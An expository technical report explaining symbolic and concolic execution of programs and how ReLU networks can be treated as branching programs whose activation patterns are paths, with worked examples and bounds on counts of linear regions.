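# ReLU activation patterns as program paths: symbolic execution applied to neural networks

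## Symbolic execution of programs and the parts of a ReLU network

Symbolic execution analyses a computer program by running it on symbols instead of numbers. A single symbolic run describes what the program does on every input that takes the same route through the code, whereas an ordinary test run covers only one input. Programmers have used the method since the 1970s to generate tests, find bugs and occasionally prove a program correct. A ReLU network is a neural network that does only linear arithmetic except at its rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which passes a positive number on unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Since about 2018, researchers have applied symbolic execution to these networks by treating an input's activation pattern, the list of which ReLUs are on and which are off, as the equivalent of a route through the code.

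### Running a program on symbols

Here is a short program that takes a whole number `a`:

```
function f(a):
    r = 0
    if a > 0:
        r = a
    if a > 1:
        r = r + 10
    return r
```

When the program runs on the value 5, it takes both branches and returns 15. In a symbolic run, `a` stands for any whole number. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) describes the two records that a tool keeps as it steps through the code. The first holds the current value of each variable, written as an expression in the input symbols. The second is the path condition, the constraints that an input must satisfy to get this far along this path. It starts as "true", since every input reaches the first line. At the first `if`, both outcomes are possible, so the tool splits the run into two copies and adds `a > 0` to the path condition of one and `a ≤ 0`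 to that of the other. Each copy then reaches the second `if` separately.

| First test | Second test | Path condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | a > 0 and a > 1 | a + 10 |
| true | false | a > 0 and a ≤ 1 | a |
| false | true | a ≤ 0 and a > 1 | no such input |
| false | false | a ≤ 0 and a ≤ 1 | 0 |

Two if-statements allow four combinations, but only three of them can happen here. The tool establishes this with a constraint solver, a program that takes a formula and either returns values that satisfy it or reports that there are none. For the third row, the solver reports that no number is both at most 0 and greater than 1, so the tool drops the path. Baldoni and colleagues, who use the same contradiction as their example of pruning, note that this loses nothing because no real run could follow that path. For the second row, the solver returns `a = 1`, the only whole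 number that fits. This value can be used as a test input that makes the original program follow exactly that path.

King gave the method this form in *Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (1976) while working at IBM, where he and his colleagues had been building an interactive system called EFFIGY since 1973. At an if-statement, King's rule is to check whether the path condition already settles the test. If it does, the run continues down the only possible side. Otherwise the run forks, and the forks form a tree. King points out that every finished branch of the tree has at least one concrete input that follows it, and that no input satisfies the path conditions of two finished branches. The path conditions therefore divide the inputs into non-overlapping pieces, each with one symbolic result.

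The pieces can be very large. King ran a binary search on a five-element array, using symbols for the elements and the search value, and got eleven finished paths that cover every sorted array of five numbers and every search value. When the tree is finite and the programmer has specified what counts as a correct result, exploring the whole tree is the same as proving the program correct. King said this is the exception, because most programs have infinite trees. He added that once a program multiplies its inputs together, it can be impossible for any theorem prover to decide whether a branch is possible.

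Most users of the method want an input that breaks the program, which is a more modest goal than a proof. The opening example in Baldoni and colleagues is a function of two integers `a` and `b` that must never finish with its variables `x` and `y` equal. It sets `x` to 1 and `y` to 0. If `a` is not zero, it changes `y` to 4, and if `b` is then zero, it also changes `x` to 2(a + b). The difference x − y is 1 on one path, −3 on another, and 2(a + b) − 4 on the third. Only the third can be zero. The solver combines the equation 2(a + b) − 4 = 0 with the path condition and returns `a = 2` and `b = 0`. Each input has $2^{32}$ possible values, so random testing would be very unlikely to find the failure.

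### Concolic testing

Purely symbolic execution gets stuck on real software when the program calls a library whose source code is missing or computes an expression that the solver cannot handle. Concolic testing avoids much of this problem by running the program on a concrete input and collecting the path condition along the way. The tool then negates one of the conditions, uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the altered path condition, and runs the program again on that input.

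*DART*, the tool Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen presented in 2005, works this way. Their first example is a function of `x` and `y` that crashes if `x ≠ y` and `2x = x + 10`. DART began with random values, 269167349 for `x` and 889801541 for `y`. The first condition was true and the second was false, so the path condition was `x ≠ y` and `2x ≠ x + 10`. DART negated the second part to get `2x = x + 10`, and its solver returned `x = 10` and left `y` unchanged. The second run, with these values, crashed. Random testing would have had about a one in $2^{32}$ chance of drawing that `x` on each attempt.

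The concrete run also saves work, because a path that the program has just taken is known to be possible and needs no solver to confirm it. Where the program multiplies two inputs together, DART can substitute the actual number from the current run and continue, but the search may then miss paths. The tool sets a flag whenever it makes such a substitution, and it can report at the end of its search that it has covered every feasible path only if no flag has been set.

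The word "concolic", from "concrete" and "symbolic", comes from *CUTE* (Sen, Marinov and Agha, 2005), which extended the approach to C programs whose inputs include pointers and linked data. *CUTE* credits Larson and Austin with first combining the two kinds of run, though they used the solver only to find violations along the path already taken. Three years later, KLEE went back to forking at each branch and became one of the best-known tools of its kind. In *KLEE*, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler ran it on 452 programs and found 56 serious bugs, including three that had been in the basic command-line utilities of Unix-like systems for more than 15 years. In *Symbolic Execution for Software Testing*, Cadar and Sen attribute the late success of this 1970s idea to much better constraint solvers and the mixing of concrete with symbolic runs.

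### Path explosion

The number of paths limits all these tools. If a program has $k$ branches in a row and every combination of outcomes is possible, it has $2^k$ paths, so ten branches give 1,024 paths and thirty give more than a billion. Real branches often constrain one another, as in the table above, where one of the four combinations is impossible. King gives the example of a program with two loops that both run N times. Execution forks on every iteration of the first loop because N is unknown, but it never forks in the second because the path condition has fixed N by then.

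Loops can also make the number of paths infinite. A program that keeps reading numbers until one is zero or negative has one path that reads a single number, another that reads two, and so on. Baldoni and colleagues write the condition for the path that goes round the loop $k$ times as the first $k$ numbers being positive and the next one not. Such a path exists for every $k$, so a program only a few lines long has an infinite tree. Symbolic execution usually stops after a set number of turns, which risks missing whatever happens later.

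In practice, memory fills up early. Cadar and colleagues report that even small programs often produce tens or hundreds of thousands of simultaneous states in the first few minutes. When they tested Unix utilities with memory capped at one gigabyte, the highest count was 95,982 states, for `hostid`, a program that only prints a number identifying the machine.

Path merging reduces the number of symbolic states by replacing several states at the same program point with one. The merge can be loose, with some loss of precision, or exact. In an exact merge, as *State Merging with Quantifiers in Symbolic Execution* (Trabish and Shoham, 2023) defines it, the new path condition joins the old ones with "or", and each variable holds an if-then-else expression. Merging leaves fewer states but larger formulas, which put more strain on the solver (Kuznetsov, Kinder and colleagues, 2012, *Efficient State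 Merging in Symbolic Execution*).

That strain matters because constraint solving was already the slowest part. Cadar and colleagues found that it almost always took more time than everything else KLEE did. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025), a survey of security applications, still ranks it as the main bottleneck and describes path explosion as a problem that tools reduce but don't eliminate.

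### Feedforward ReLU networks

A feedforward network turns a list of numbers into another list of numbers by passing it through a fixed sequence of layers. Schlüter and Nolte (2022), in *Introduction to Symbolic Execution of Neural Networks*, write such a network as an alternation of two kinds of function,

$$N = \alpha_l \circ \sigma \circ \cdots \circ \sigma \circ \alpha_1,$$

which one reads from right to left. Each $\alpha$ is an affine map, $\alpha(x) = Wx + b$: every neuron in the layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its own weights, adds them up and adds a constant called the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation, $z$. The function $\sigma$ is the activation function, which acts on each pre-activation separately. In a ReLU network it is $\max(0, z)$. Training sets the weights and biases; everything that follows concerns a network whose training is over, so that $W$ and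 $b$ are known constants.

Two affine maps in a row make another affine map, since $W_2(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2W_1)x + (W_2b_1 + b_2)$, so without the activation function even a hundred layers would collapse into one. The ReLU prevents this because it bends at zero.

The running example in Schlüter and Nolte is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, a layer of four ReLUs, a layer of three, and one output. Write $h_1$ to $h_4$ for what comes out of the first four ReLUs and $g_1$ to $g_3$ for what comes out of the next three. The affine parts are then:

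```
first layer:    a + 2b,   a − 2b,   −a − 2b,   −a + 2b
second layer:   h1 + h2 + h3 + h4 − 2,   h1 − 6,   h4 − 6
output:         −g1 + 3·g2 + 3·g3
```

For the input (3, 1), the first four pre-activations are 5, 1, −5 and −1, which the ReLUs turn into 5, 1, 0 and 0. The next three are 4, −1 and −6, which become 4, 0 and 0. The output is −4.

A classification network has one output for each class and assigns the input to the class with the largest output. For instance, a network that classifies handwritten digits has ten outputs, and it labels an image "7" when the output for 7 exceeds the other nine.

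### What a verification question looks like

To verify a network is to prove that its output satisfies some condition for every input in a given set. Schlüter and Nolte put the general form as

$$\forall x\; \big(\mathit{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathit{post}(N(x))\big),$$

where *pre* picks out the inputs in question and *post* is the condition on the output.

It is easy to prove that the output of the small network above is never positive when $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1. In that range $a + 2b$ and $-a + 2b$ are at most 3, so $h_1$ and $h_4$ are also at most 3. The second and third pre-activations of the next layer are then at most −3, so $g_2$ and $g_3$ are zero. The output is therefore $-g_1$, which cannot be positive because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. This proves the claim for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. The claim is false if $a$ and $b$ can range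 from −5 to 5, because the input (0, 5) gives an output of 6.

For classifiers the standard question is local robustness. Take an input $x_0$ that the network puts in class $c$, and a small distance $\varepsilon$. The network is robust at $x_0$ if every input that differs from $x_0$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate also lands in class $c$, which means that

$$N_c(x) > N_j(x) \quad \text{for every other class } j \text{ and every such } x.$$

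An input that breaks this condition is an adversarial example. Such inputs are common in ordinary trained networks, and the change to the original is often too slight for a person to see.

Testing can find an adversarial example but can rarely rule one out. In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, letting each pixel keep its value or move one shade up or down gives $3^{784}$ images, a number with 375 digits. A proof has to cover all of them at once. The usual method is to search for a counterexample, an input that satisfies *pre* and for which *post* fails. The property is false if a solver finds one and holds if the solver proves that none exists. Three kinds of solver are mostly used for this. An LP (linear programming) solver finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, and the best value of a linear expression under them. A MILP (mixed-integer linear programming) solver does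 the same when some of the variables must be whole numbers. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, the kind that symbolic execution tools normally use, takes formulas that combine arithmetic with "and", "or" and "not".

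## How a ReLU network turns into a program with branches

A ReLU network written as a formula has no branches, because every input goes through the same multiplications and additions in the same order. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) listed this among the obstacles to executing such a network symbolically. They addressed it by treating max(0, z) as a conditional that returns z if z > 0 and 0 otherwise. Their tool, DeepCheck, rewrites every neuron this way to produce an ordinary program with the same outputs as the network. The path an input takes through that program shows which ReLUs the input activates.

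### From layers to statements

Two inputs and four ReLUs are enough to show each step. The first layer has three ReLUs, and the second has one, whose value is also the output:

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1),\quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2),\quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1),$$

$$y = h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3,\qquad h_4 = \max(0, y - \tfrac12).$$

Schlüter and Nolte translate a network by three rules. The layers become blocks of code that run one after the other, each affine map becomes an assignment, and each activation function becomes a choice between cases. Here the rules give:

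```
function N(x1, x2):
    z1 = x1
    z2 = x2
    z3 = x1 + x2 - 1
    if z1 > 0: h1 = z1   else: h1 = 0
    if z2 > 0: h2 = z2   else: h2 = 0
    if z3 > 0: h3 = z3   else: h3 = 0
    z4 = h1 + h2 - 2*h3 - 1/2
    if z4 > 0: h4 = z4   else: h4 = 0
    return h4
```

A network with N ReLUs becomes a program with N if-statements and therefore at most $2^N$ paths, here 16. Schlüter and Nolte note that one could also write a layer of n ReLUs as a single choice among $2^n$ cases. Testing the neurons one at a time keeps the code short but doesn't change the number of paths.

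The branch is not always visible in the source code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents networks as C programs for general-purpose software verifiers and writes the ReLU as `fmaxf(x, 0.0f)`, a call to a library function that returns the larger of two numbers. The two cases are inside `fmaxf`, and a verifier still has to handle both to give an exact answer.

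The outcome of one such test is the neuron's phase, which is on if its pre-activation z is positive and off otherwise. One can write an input's activation pattern as a string with one digit per ReLU, 1 for on and 0 for off. For the input (0.9, 0.4), the first three pre-activations are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3, so y is 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.7 and the output is 0.2. All four ReLUs are on, so the pattern is 1111.

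### One path, one matrix

Once the pattern is fixed, the program contains no more choices. Each `if` has become either "keep z" or "set to zero", and both of these are linear operations. For layer $\ell$, let $D^{(\ell)}$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Multiplying the layer's pre-activations by this matrix does exactly what the ReLUs do on that path. Affine maps compose into affine maps, so every pre-activation on the path has the form $z^{(\ell)} = A^{(\ell)}x + c^{(\ell)}$, where $x$ is the original input. The first layer has $A^{(1)} = W^{(1)}$ and $c^{(1)} = b^{(1)}$, and each later one follows from the layer before:

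$$A^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell+1)} D^{(\ell)} A^{(\ell)}, \qquad c^{(\ell+1)} = W^{(\ell+1)} D^{(\ell)} c^{(\ell)} + b^{(\ell+1)}.$$

In the example the weights and biases are

$$W^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\quad b^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix},\quad W^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2 \end{pmatrix},\quad b^{(2)} = -\tfrac12.$$

If the first three ReLUs are all on, $D^{(1)}$ is the identity matrix. The product $W^{(2)}W^{(1)}$ is $(-1\;\; -1)$ and the constant is $2 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$, so $z_4 = \tfrac32 - x_1 - x_2$. For the input (0.9, 0.4) this gives 0.2, as before. If $h_3$ is off, the last diagonal entry of $D^{(1)}$ is zero, which removes the third row of $W^{(1)}$ from the calculation. The same formula then gives $z_4 = x_1 + x_2 - \tfrac12$.

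*Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) carries out this calculation one neuron at a time. The symbolic state consists of the rest of the network, one affine function and the path condition so far. At each ReLU the state forks into two copies. One keeps the affine function, and the other multiplies it by the identity matrix with that neuron's diagonal entry set to zero. The affine function never needs more than one matrix and one vector, however many layers the run has passed through, whereas the expression for a variable in an ordinary program can keep growing.

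### The path condition is a polyhedron

Each phase also constrains the input. A neuron is on when its pre-activation is positive and off when it is at most zero. Every pre-activation on the path is an affine function of $x$, so each constraint is a linear inequality, and the inputs that satisfy it lie on one side of a line, a plane or the higher-dimensional equivalent. The path condition is N such inequalities joined by "and". The inputs that satisfy it form a convex polyhedron, which means that if two inputs have the same pattern, so does every input on the line segment between them.

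Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show by induction that an input satisfies the whole list of inequalities exactly when it has the given pattern, even though the formula for a neuron in layer five assumes the phases of the first four layers. The first layer's formulas hold for every input. Any input that satisfies the first layer's inequalities has the phases that the pattern prescribes for that layer, so the second layer's formulas are correct for that input, and so on through the last layer. One can write down the inequalities for any string of N digits, and the pattern is feasible if at least one input satisfies them all.

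An LP solver can decide whether a path is feasible. King's warning about programs that multiply their inputs together does not apply, because a trained network only multiplies inputs by constants. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues prove that the polyhedra cover the whole input space without overlapping after every statement of the program, including the last.

The first layer of the example tests whether $x_1 > 0$, $x_2 > 0$ and $x_1 + x_2 > 1$. If the inputs can be anywhere in the plane, seven of the eight combinations are possible. The exception is 001, because two numbers that are both at most zero cannot add up to more than 1. When the first three ReLUs are all off, y is 0 and $z_4$ is −1/2, so the fourth, $h_4$, must also be off. On each of the other six paths, $h_4$ can be on or off, which gives 13 feasible patterns out of 16.

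### Stable and unstable neurons

A verification question usually concerns a limited set of inputs, and on such a set many of the tests have a foregone conclusion. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ both lie strictly between 0 and 1. Then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are on for every input. They are stable on this set, while $h_3$ and $h_4$ are unstable, because some of the inputs turn them on and others turn them off. A stable neuron needs no branch. As Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, one can replace a neuron that is always on by the identity and delete a neuron that is always off. If U neurons are unstable, there are at most $2^U$ patterns, as *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) notes. Here U is 2, and all four of the remaining patterns occur:

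| Pattern | Path condition inside the unit square | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1/2 | 0 |
| 1101 | 1/2 < x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1/2 |
| 1111 | 1 < x₁ + x₂ < 3/2 | 3/2 − x₁ − x₂ |
| 1110 | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3/2 | 0 |

Networks of realistic size are too large for anyone to identify the stable neurons by inspection, so tools compute a lower and an upper bound for each pre-activation. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which propagates the range of the inputs layer by layer. Plate and colleagues note that this gives loose bounds because it ignores the dependencies between neurons. In the example, interval arithmetic gives bounds of 0 and 1 for each of $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, and therefore bounds of −5/2 and 3/2 for $z_4$. The true range of $z_4$ is from −1/2 to 1/2, because $h_3$ can only be large when $h_1$ and $h_2$ are large too.

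Because these bounds are loose, a tool may label a neuron unstable even though its phase is fixed. If the last ReLU were max(0, y − 3/2) instead, the neuron would always be off, since y never exceeds 1 on the square. But interval arithmetic would still allow y to reach 2, which would put the upper bound of the pre-activation at 1/2. The extra branch takes time to explore but doesn't make the answer wrong, since one of its two sides is empty.

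### One test, two boundaries

The program tests $h_4$ only once, but the on/off boundary of $h_4$ in the unit square is two parallel lines, $x_1 + x_2 = 1/2$ and $x_1 + x_2 = 3/2$. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), y rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, where $h_3$ switches on and its weight of −2 makes y fall back to 0. So y passes 1/2 twice, once on each line. The single condition in the source code, `z4 > 0`, becomes a different inequality in $x_1$ and $x_2$ depending on whether $h_3$ is on.

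The boundary also has corners when drawn over the whole plane. Below the horizontal axis, where $h_2$ is off, the nearer line continues as $x_1 = 1/2$ and the farther one as $x_1 + 2x_2 = 3/2$. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such boundaries bent hyperplanes. A neuron in the first layer has a flat boundary. A deeper neuron's boundary is flat within each region where no earlier neuron changes phase, and it can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary.

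At least one neuron changes phase when an input crosses from one polyhedron to the next, which is why *Hyperlyve* (2026), a method for proving that control systems are stable, calls these pieces "activation regions". Along the diagonal, the pattern goes from 1100 to 1101, 1111 and then 1110, changing one digit at each step.

### Patterns, linear regions and affine functions

The first and last rows of the table have different patterns but the same output, 0. Their inputs form two triangles in opposite corners of the square, separated by a band where the output is positive. An activation pattern, a linear region and an affine function are therefore different things. A linear region is a maximal connected piece of the input space on which the network computes one affine function, even if the activation pattern varies within it. On the unit square, the network has four linear regions but computes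 only three distinct affine functions.

All three counts differ once the inputs range over the whole plane:

| | Inside the unit square | Whole plane |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible patterns | 4 | 13 |
| Linear regions | 4 | 8 |
| Distinct affine functions | 3 | 7 |

The drop from 13 activation regions to 8 linear regions comes from $h_4$. When it is off, the output is 0 whatever the first layer does. The patterns 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100 lie next to one another around the origin and form a single linear region. The patterns 1110, 1010 and 0110 form another on the far side. Hanin and Rolnick give this as one reason the two counts can differ: ReLUs zero out an entire layer, and many activation regions merge. Two neighbouring patterns can also have the same affine function, but that takes unusual weights. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the two counts are close for typical weights, so this example,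 with only one neuron in its second layer, exaggerates the gap.

Linear regions also need not be convex. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers as $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_2 - \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, a construction from Huybrechs (2025), *On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks*. Applying one more ReLU gives $\max(0, \min(x_1, x_2))$, which is zero wherever either input is zero or negative. This region is L-shaped and covers three quarters of the plane. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot describe it, so no single activation pattern can cover it.

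The literature uses these terms loosely. Plate and colleagues call the polyhedron of each feasible pattern a "linear region", so the example would have 13. Stargalla and colleagues sorted 22 papers by the definition they use and found six definitions that are not equivalent. They illustrate the difference with a network of six ReLUs that has seven activation patterns and three affine functions. An activation pattern corresponds to a program path, so a tool that examines paths one by one has to go through the activation patterns. An affine function corresponds to the result of a path, and several patterns can share one, just as two paths through an ordinary program can return the same expression.

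### When a pre-activation is exactly zero

Both branches of the ReLU return 0 at z = 0, so, as Huybrechs points out, the output is the same whether the program tests `z > 0` or `z >= 0`. Because the branches agree there, a ReLU network's output can never jump, which limits what the network can express. The short program at the start of the report adds 10 when `a` exceeds 1. A network can imitate this with $10\max(0, a - 1) - 10\max(0, a - 2)$, which adds the right amount for every whole number. Between 1 and 2, though, the amount rises steadily from 0 to 10, and larger weights can shorten this interval but not eliminate it.

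The choice between `z > 0` and `z >= 0` as the test for whether a ReLU is on affects which patterns exist. Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues use the function $|x_1 - x_2|$ as their running example. A network computes it as $\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \max(0, x_2 - x_1)$. Away from the diagonal $x_1 = x_2$, exactly one of the two ReLUs is on. On the diagonal, both pre-activations are zero, so `z > 0` gives the pattern 00 and `z >= 0`, which they use, gives 11. The pattern 11 never occurs under the first test, and 00 never occurs under the second. The pattern that does occur is confined to the diagonal, which has no area.

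Other conventions avoid choosing whether a neuron at zero is on or off. Hanin and Rolnick define activation regions by strict inequalities, so points on a boundary belong to no region. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) counts a neuron at zero as both on and off, so neighbouring polyhedra both include the border between them.

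In the same small network, two neurons switch at the same border, so crossing the diagonal changes the pattern from 10 directly to 01. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) lists all the regions in a bounded domain, assuming that this never happens. That assumption is reasonable for trained weights but can fail for a network built by hand.

Patterns confined to a boundary can outnumber the rest. If the unit square includes its edges, then under the test `z > 0`, $h_1$ is off wherever $x_1 = 0$, and $h_2$ is off wherever $x_2 = 0$. This adds five patterns, all on the left and bottom edges: 0000, 1000, 1001, 0100 and 0101. The total rises from four to nine, but the output is unchanged. With `z >= 0` there are still four patterns.

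Whether a neuron counts as stable also depends on the convention. On the square, including its edges, $z_1$ has a lower bound of exactly 0. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) counts such a neuron as active, but *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) requires a lower bound strictly above zero and would class it as unstable. A tool that follows the stricter rule might split on $h_1$ and spend time on a case that contains only one edge of the square.

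### Other units that branch

Any activation function made of straight pieces gives a branch with one case per piece, whereas a smooth function such as the sigmoid has no pieces to branch on. The leaky ReLU returns z when z is positive and a small multiple γz otherwise, so its paths collapse in the same way, with γ in place of 0 on the diagonal of the matrix. Hard tanh has three cases, returning −1 for z below −1, z itself between −1 and 1, and 1 for z above 1. The outer cases produce constants, so the collapse needs an added vector as well as a diagonal matrix. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, work out the splits for both functions. When every unstable neuron has K pieces, the limit of $2^U$ patterns becomes $K^U$, so ten unstable hard tanh units allow up to 59,049 patterns, compared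 with 1,024 for ten ReLUs.

Antal and colleagues also treat the unit step, which returns one constant below a threshold and another at or above it. Like the ReLU, it has two cases, but its output jumps at the threshold, so the choice between `>` and `>=` changes what the network computes there.

Max pooling, which is common in image networks, returns the largest number in a group. It has one path for each number that could be the largest, and the path condition requires that number to be at least as large as each of the others. Huybrechs's formula $\max(a, b) = \max(0, a - b) + b$ computes the maximum of two numbers with a single ReLU. For a group of four, one can use two ReLUs to compare the numbers in pairs and a third to compare the larger numbers from each pair. This version computes the same function but has eight feasible paths instead of four, because the activation pattern also records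 which number is larger in the pair that does not contain the maximum.

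## How many activation patterns can occur

In a network with N ReLUs, no input can produce many of the $2^N$ combinations of phases, as with one of the eight in the first layer of the earlier example. The number of patterns that occur depends on the number of inputs, how the ReLUs are divided among layers, and the weights. The counts below exclude patterns that occur only on a boundary.

### One layer

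Each ReLU in the first layer switches between active and inactive at a hyperplane, which is a point when the network has one input and a line when it has two. The number of activation patterns in a first layer of $n$ ReLUs is therefore the number of pieces into which $n$ hyperplanes cut the input space.

Lines in a plane show how the count grows. Suppose that $n-1$ lines are already there and that a new line crosses all of them at different points. The crossings divide the new line into $n$ segments, and each segment splits one existing piece in two, so the new line adds $n$ pieces. The same argument works for $d$ inputs. Let $R(n,d)$ be the largest possible number of pieces. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one, which has one dimension fewer, into at most $R(n-1,d-1)$ parts, and each part splits one existing piece:

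$$R(n,d) = R(n-1,d) + R(n-1,d-1), \qquad R(0,d) = R(n,0) = 1.$$

Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, which gives

$$R(n,d) = \sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{n}{i}.$$

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) takes this formula from Zaslavsky (1975). A layer reaches the maximum exactly when its hyperplanes are in general position, which for lines means no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Three lines give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, as in the example, and 24 lines give 1 + 24 + 276 = 301.

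The number of inputs $d$ affects the count more than the number of ReLUs $n$. If $n$ is much larger than $d$, the last term dominates and the count is close to $n^d/d!$, which grows much more slowly than $2^n$. If $n \le d$, the sum is exactly $2^n$, and a layer in general position produces every combination of phases.

### Folding the input space

As the earlier example showed, boundaries in later layers can bend. This lets a deep network produce many more patterns than a single layer with the same number of ReLUs. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) proved this for networks with many layers. Soon afterwards, Montúfar and colleagues gave a stronger bound and explained the extra regions geometrically, as the result of each layer folding its input.

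The simplest fold is the absolute value, $|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. It sends 3 and −3 to the same number, so anything the later layers do near 3 also happens near −3. If the later layers have ten regions on the positive side, the whole network has ten on each side.

More ReLUs make more folds. The function

$$g(x) = 4\max(0,x) - 8\max(0,x-\tfrac14) + 8\max(0,x-\tfrac12) - 8\max(0,x-\tfrac34)$$

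climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1/4, falls back to 0 at 1/2, and then does the same again. It uses four ReLUs and maps each quarter of the interval onto the whole interval. With two inputs and eight ReLUs, a layer can do this to both coordinates. It cuts the unit square into 16 small squares and stretches each one over the full unit square. A second layer of eight does the same to each of the 16, which makes 256. A third layer of eight can then draw eight lines in general position through the unit square and cut it into 37 pieces. Every one of the 256 small squares contains a copy of all 37, so the network has at least 256 × 37 = 9,472 regions. The sums and differences of ReLUs cost nothing extra because the next layer's weights absorb them.

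For $d$ inputs and $L$ layers of widths $n_1, \dots, n_L$, each at least $d$, the general lower bound on the maximum is

$$\left(\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} \left\lfloor \frac{n_l}{d} \right\rfloor^{d}\right) \sum_{j=0}^{d} \binom{n_L}{j}.$$

Each added layer multiplies the product, so for a fixed number of inputs the count grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width. The construction doesn't need exact weights. Montúfar and colleagues point out that each region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights cannot remove any region. Random weights therefore have a positive probability of producing at least as many regions, though this probability may be very small.

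### The sawtooth

With one input, two ReLUs per layer are enough for exponential growth. Telgarsky's construction, from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), repeats a single fold,

$$T(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-\tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying T twice gives two peaks and four straight pieces. After $k$ layers there are $2^k$ pieces. Twenty-four ReLUs in twelve layers of two thus produce 4,096 pieces, whereas in one layer they produce at most 25.

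The first ReLU of each layer is on everywhere inside the interval except at isolated points, so only $k$ of the $2k$ ReLUs are unstable. All $2^k$ combinations of their phases occur, so a solver cannot prune any of them, and this small network reaches the worst case for its number of unstable neurons.

A shallower network needs a great many neurons to imitate the sawtooth. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* proves that $l$ layers of $m$ ReLUs give at most $(2m)^l$ pieces on a line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a later version of the theorem that also covers approximation. For every sufficiently large $L$, there is a sawtooth that a network with on the order of $L^2$ layers and $L^2$ ReLUs computes exactly, but any network with at most $L$ layers and $2^L$ ReLUs differs from it by at least 1/32 on average. The same text cautions that practical tasks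 need not resemble a sawtooth and that training may not find the compact deep network.

Each tooth of the sawtooth climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of $2^{-k}$, so its slope is $2^k$. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by a norm based on its weights instead of by its number of neurons, and proves that this norm must grow exponentially with the number of folds at any depth. By that measure, depth has little or no advantage in representing the sawtooth.

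### Upper bounds

Each of the first two layers in the folding construction cuts a region into only 16 pieces, although eight lines can make 37. Within a region where the earlier layers' activation pattern is fixed, the next layer's boundaries lie on straight lines, so Zaslavsky's formula allows at most 37 pieces there. Three layers of eight ReLUs with two inputs can therefore have at most 37 × 37 × 37 = 50,653 patterns.

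Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, tighten this argument by keeping track of how many ReLUs are on. If only three ReLUs of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output can vary in at most three directions there, and no later layer can restore the lost directions. To get their bound, one picks a whole number $r_i \ge 0$ for each layer $i$, multiplies

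$$\binom{n_1}{r_1}\binom{n_2}{r_2}\cdots\binom{n_L}{r_L},$$

and adds up these products over every permitted choice. A choice is permitted if each $r_i$ is at most $d$, at most $n_i$, and at most $n_k - r_k$ for every earlier layer $k$. With two inputs and three layers of eight, the last condition never matters and the bound is still 50,653. For the example from the previous section, with three ReLUs followed by one, the formula gives 14, and the network had 13.

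| 24 ReLUs, two inputs | Activation patterns |
|---|---|
| One layer, maximum | 301 |
| Three layers of 8, folding construction | at least 9,472 |
| Three layers of 8, upper bound | 50,653 |
| All combinations of phases | 16,777,216 |

Even the upper bound for three layers is only 0.3 per cent of all combinations.

The bound of Serra and colleagues is sensitive to narrow layers near the input. For example, a first layer with one ReLU compresses the input to a single number, so all the boundaries of later layers are parallel. To see whether real networks behave this way, Serra and colleagues used a MILP solver to count the exact number of regions in small networks trained to classify handwritten digits. Each network had 22 ReLUs split between two layers, and there were ten networks for each possible split. The counts rose and fell with the layer widths much as the bound did.

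Depth can increase the number of patterns exponentially only in networks with few inputs, and in other networks it can reduce the number. Two ReLUs side by side, with at least two inputs, can produce all four combinations of phases. If one feeds into the other, the second receives a constant whenever the first is off, so its phase is fixed there and at most three combinations are possible. Serra and colleagues prove that, with layers of equal width and at least as many inputs as ReLUs, a deep network always has a smaller maximum number of patterns than a single layer with the same number of ReLUs.

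### Networks with random weights

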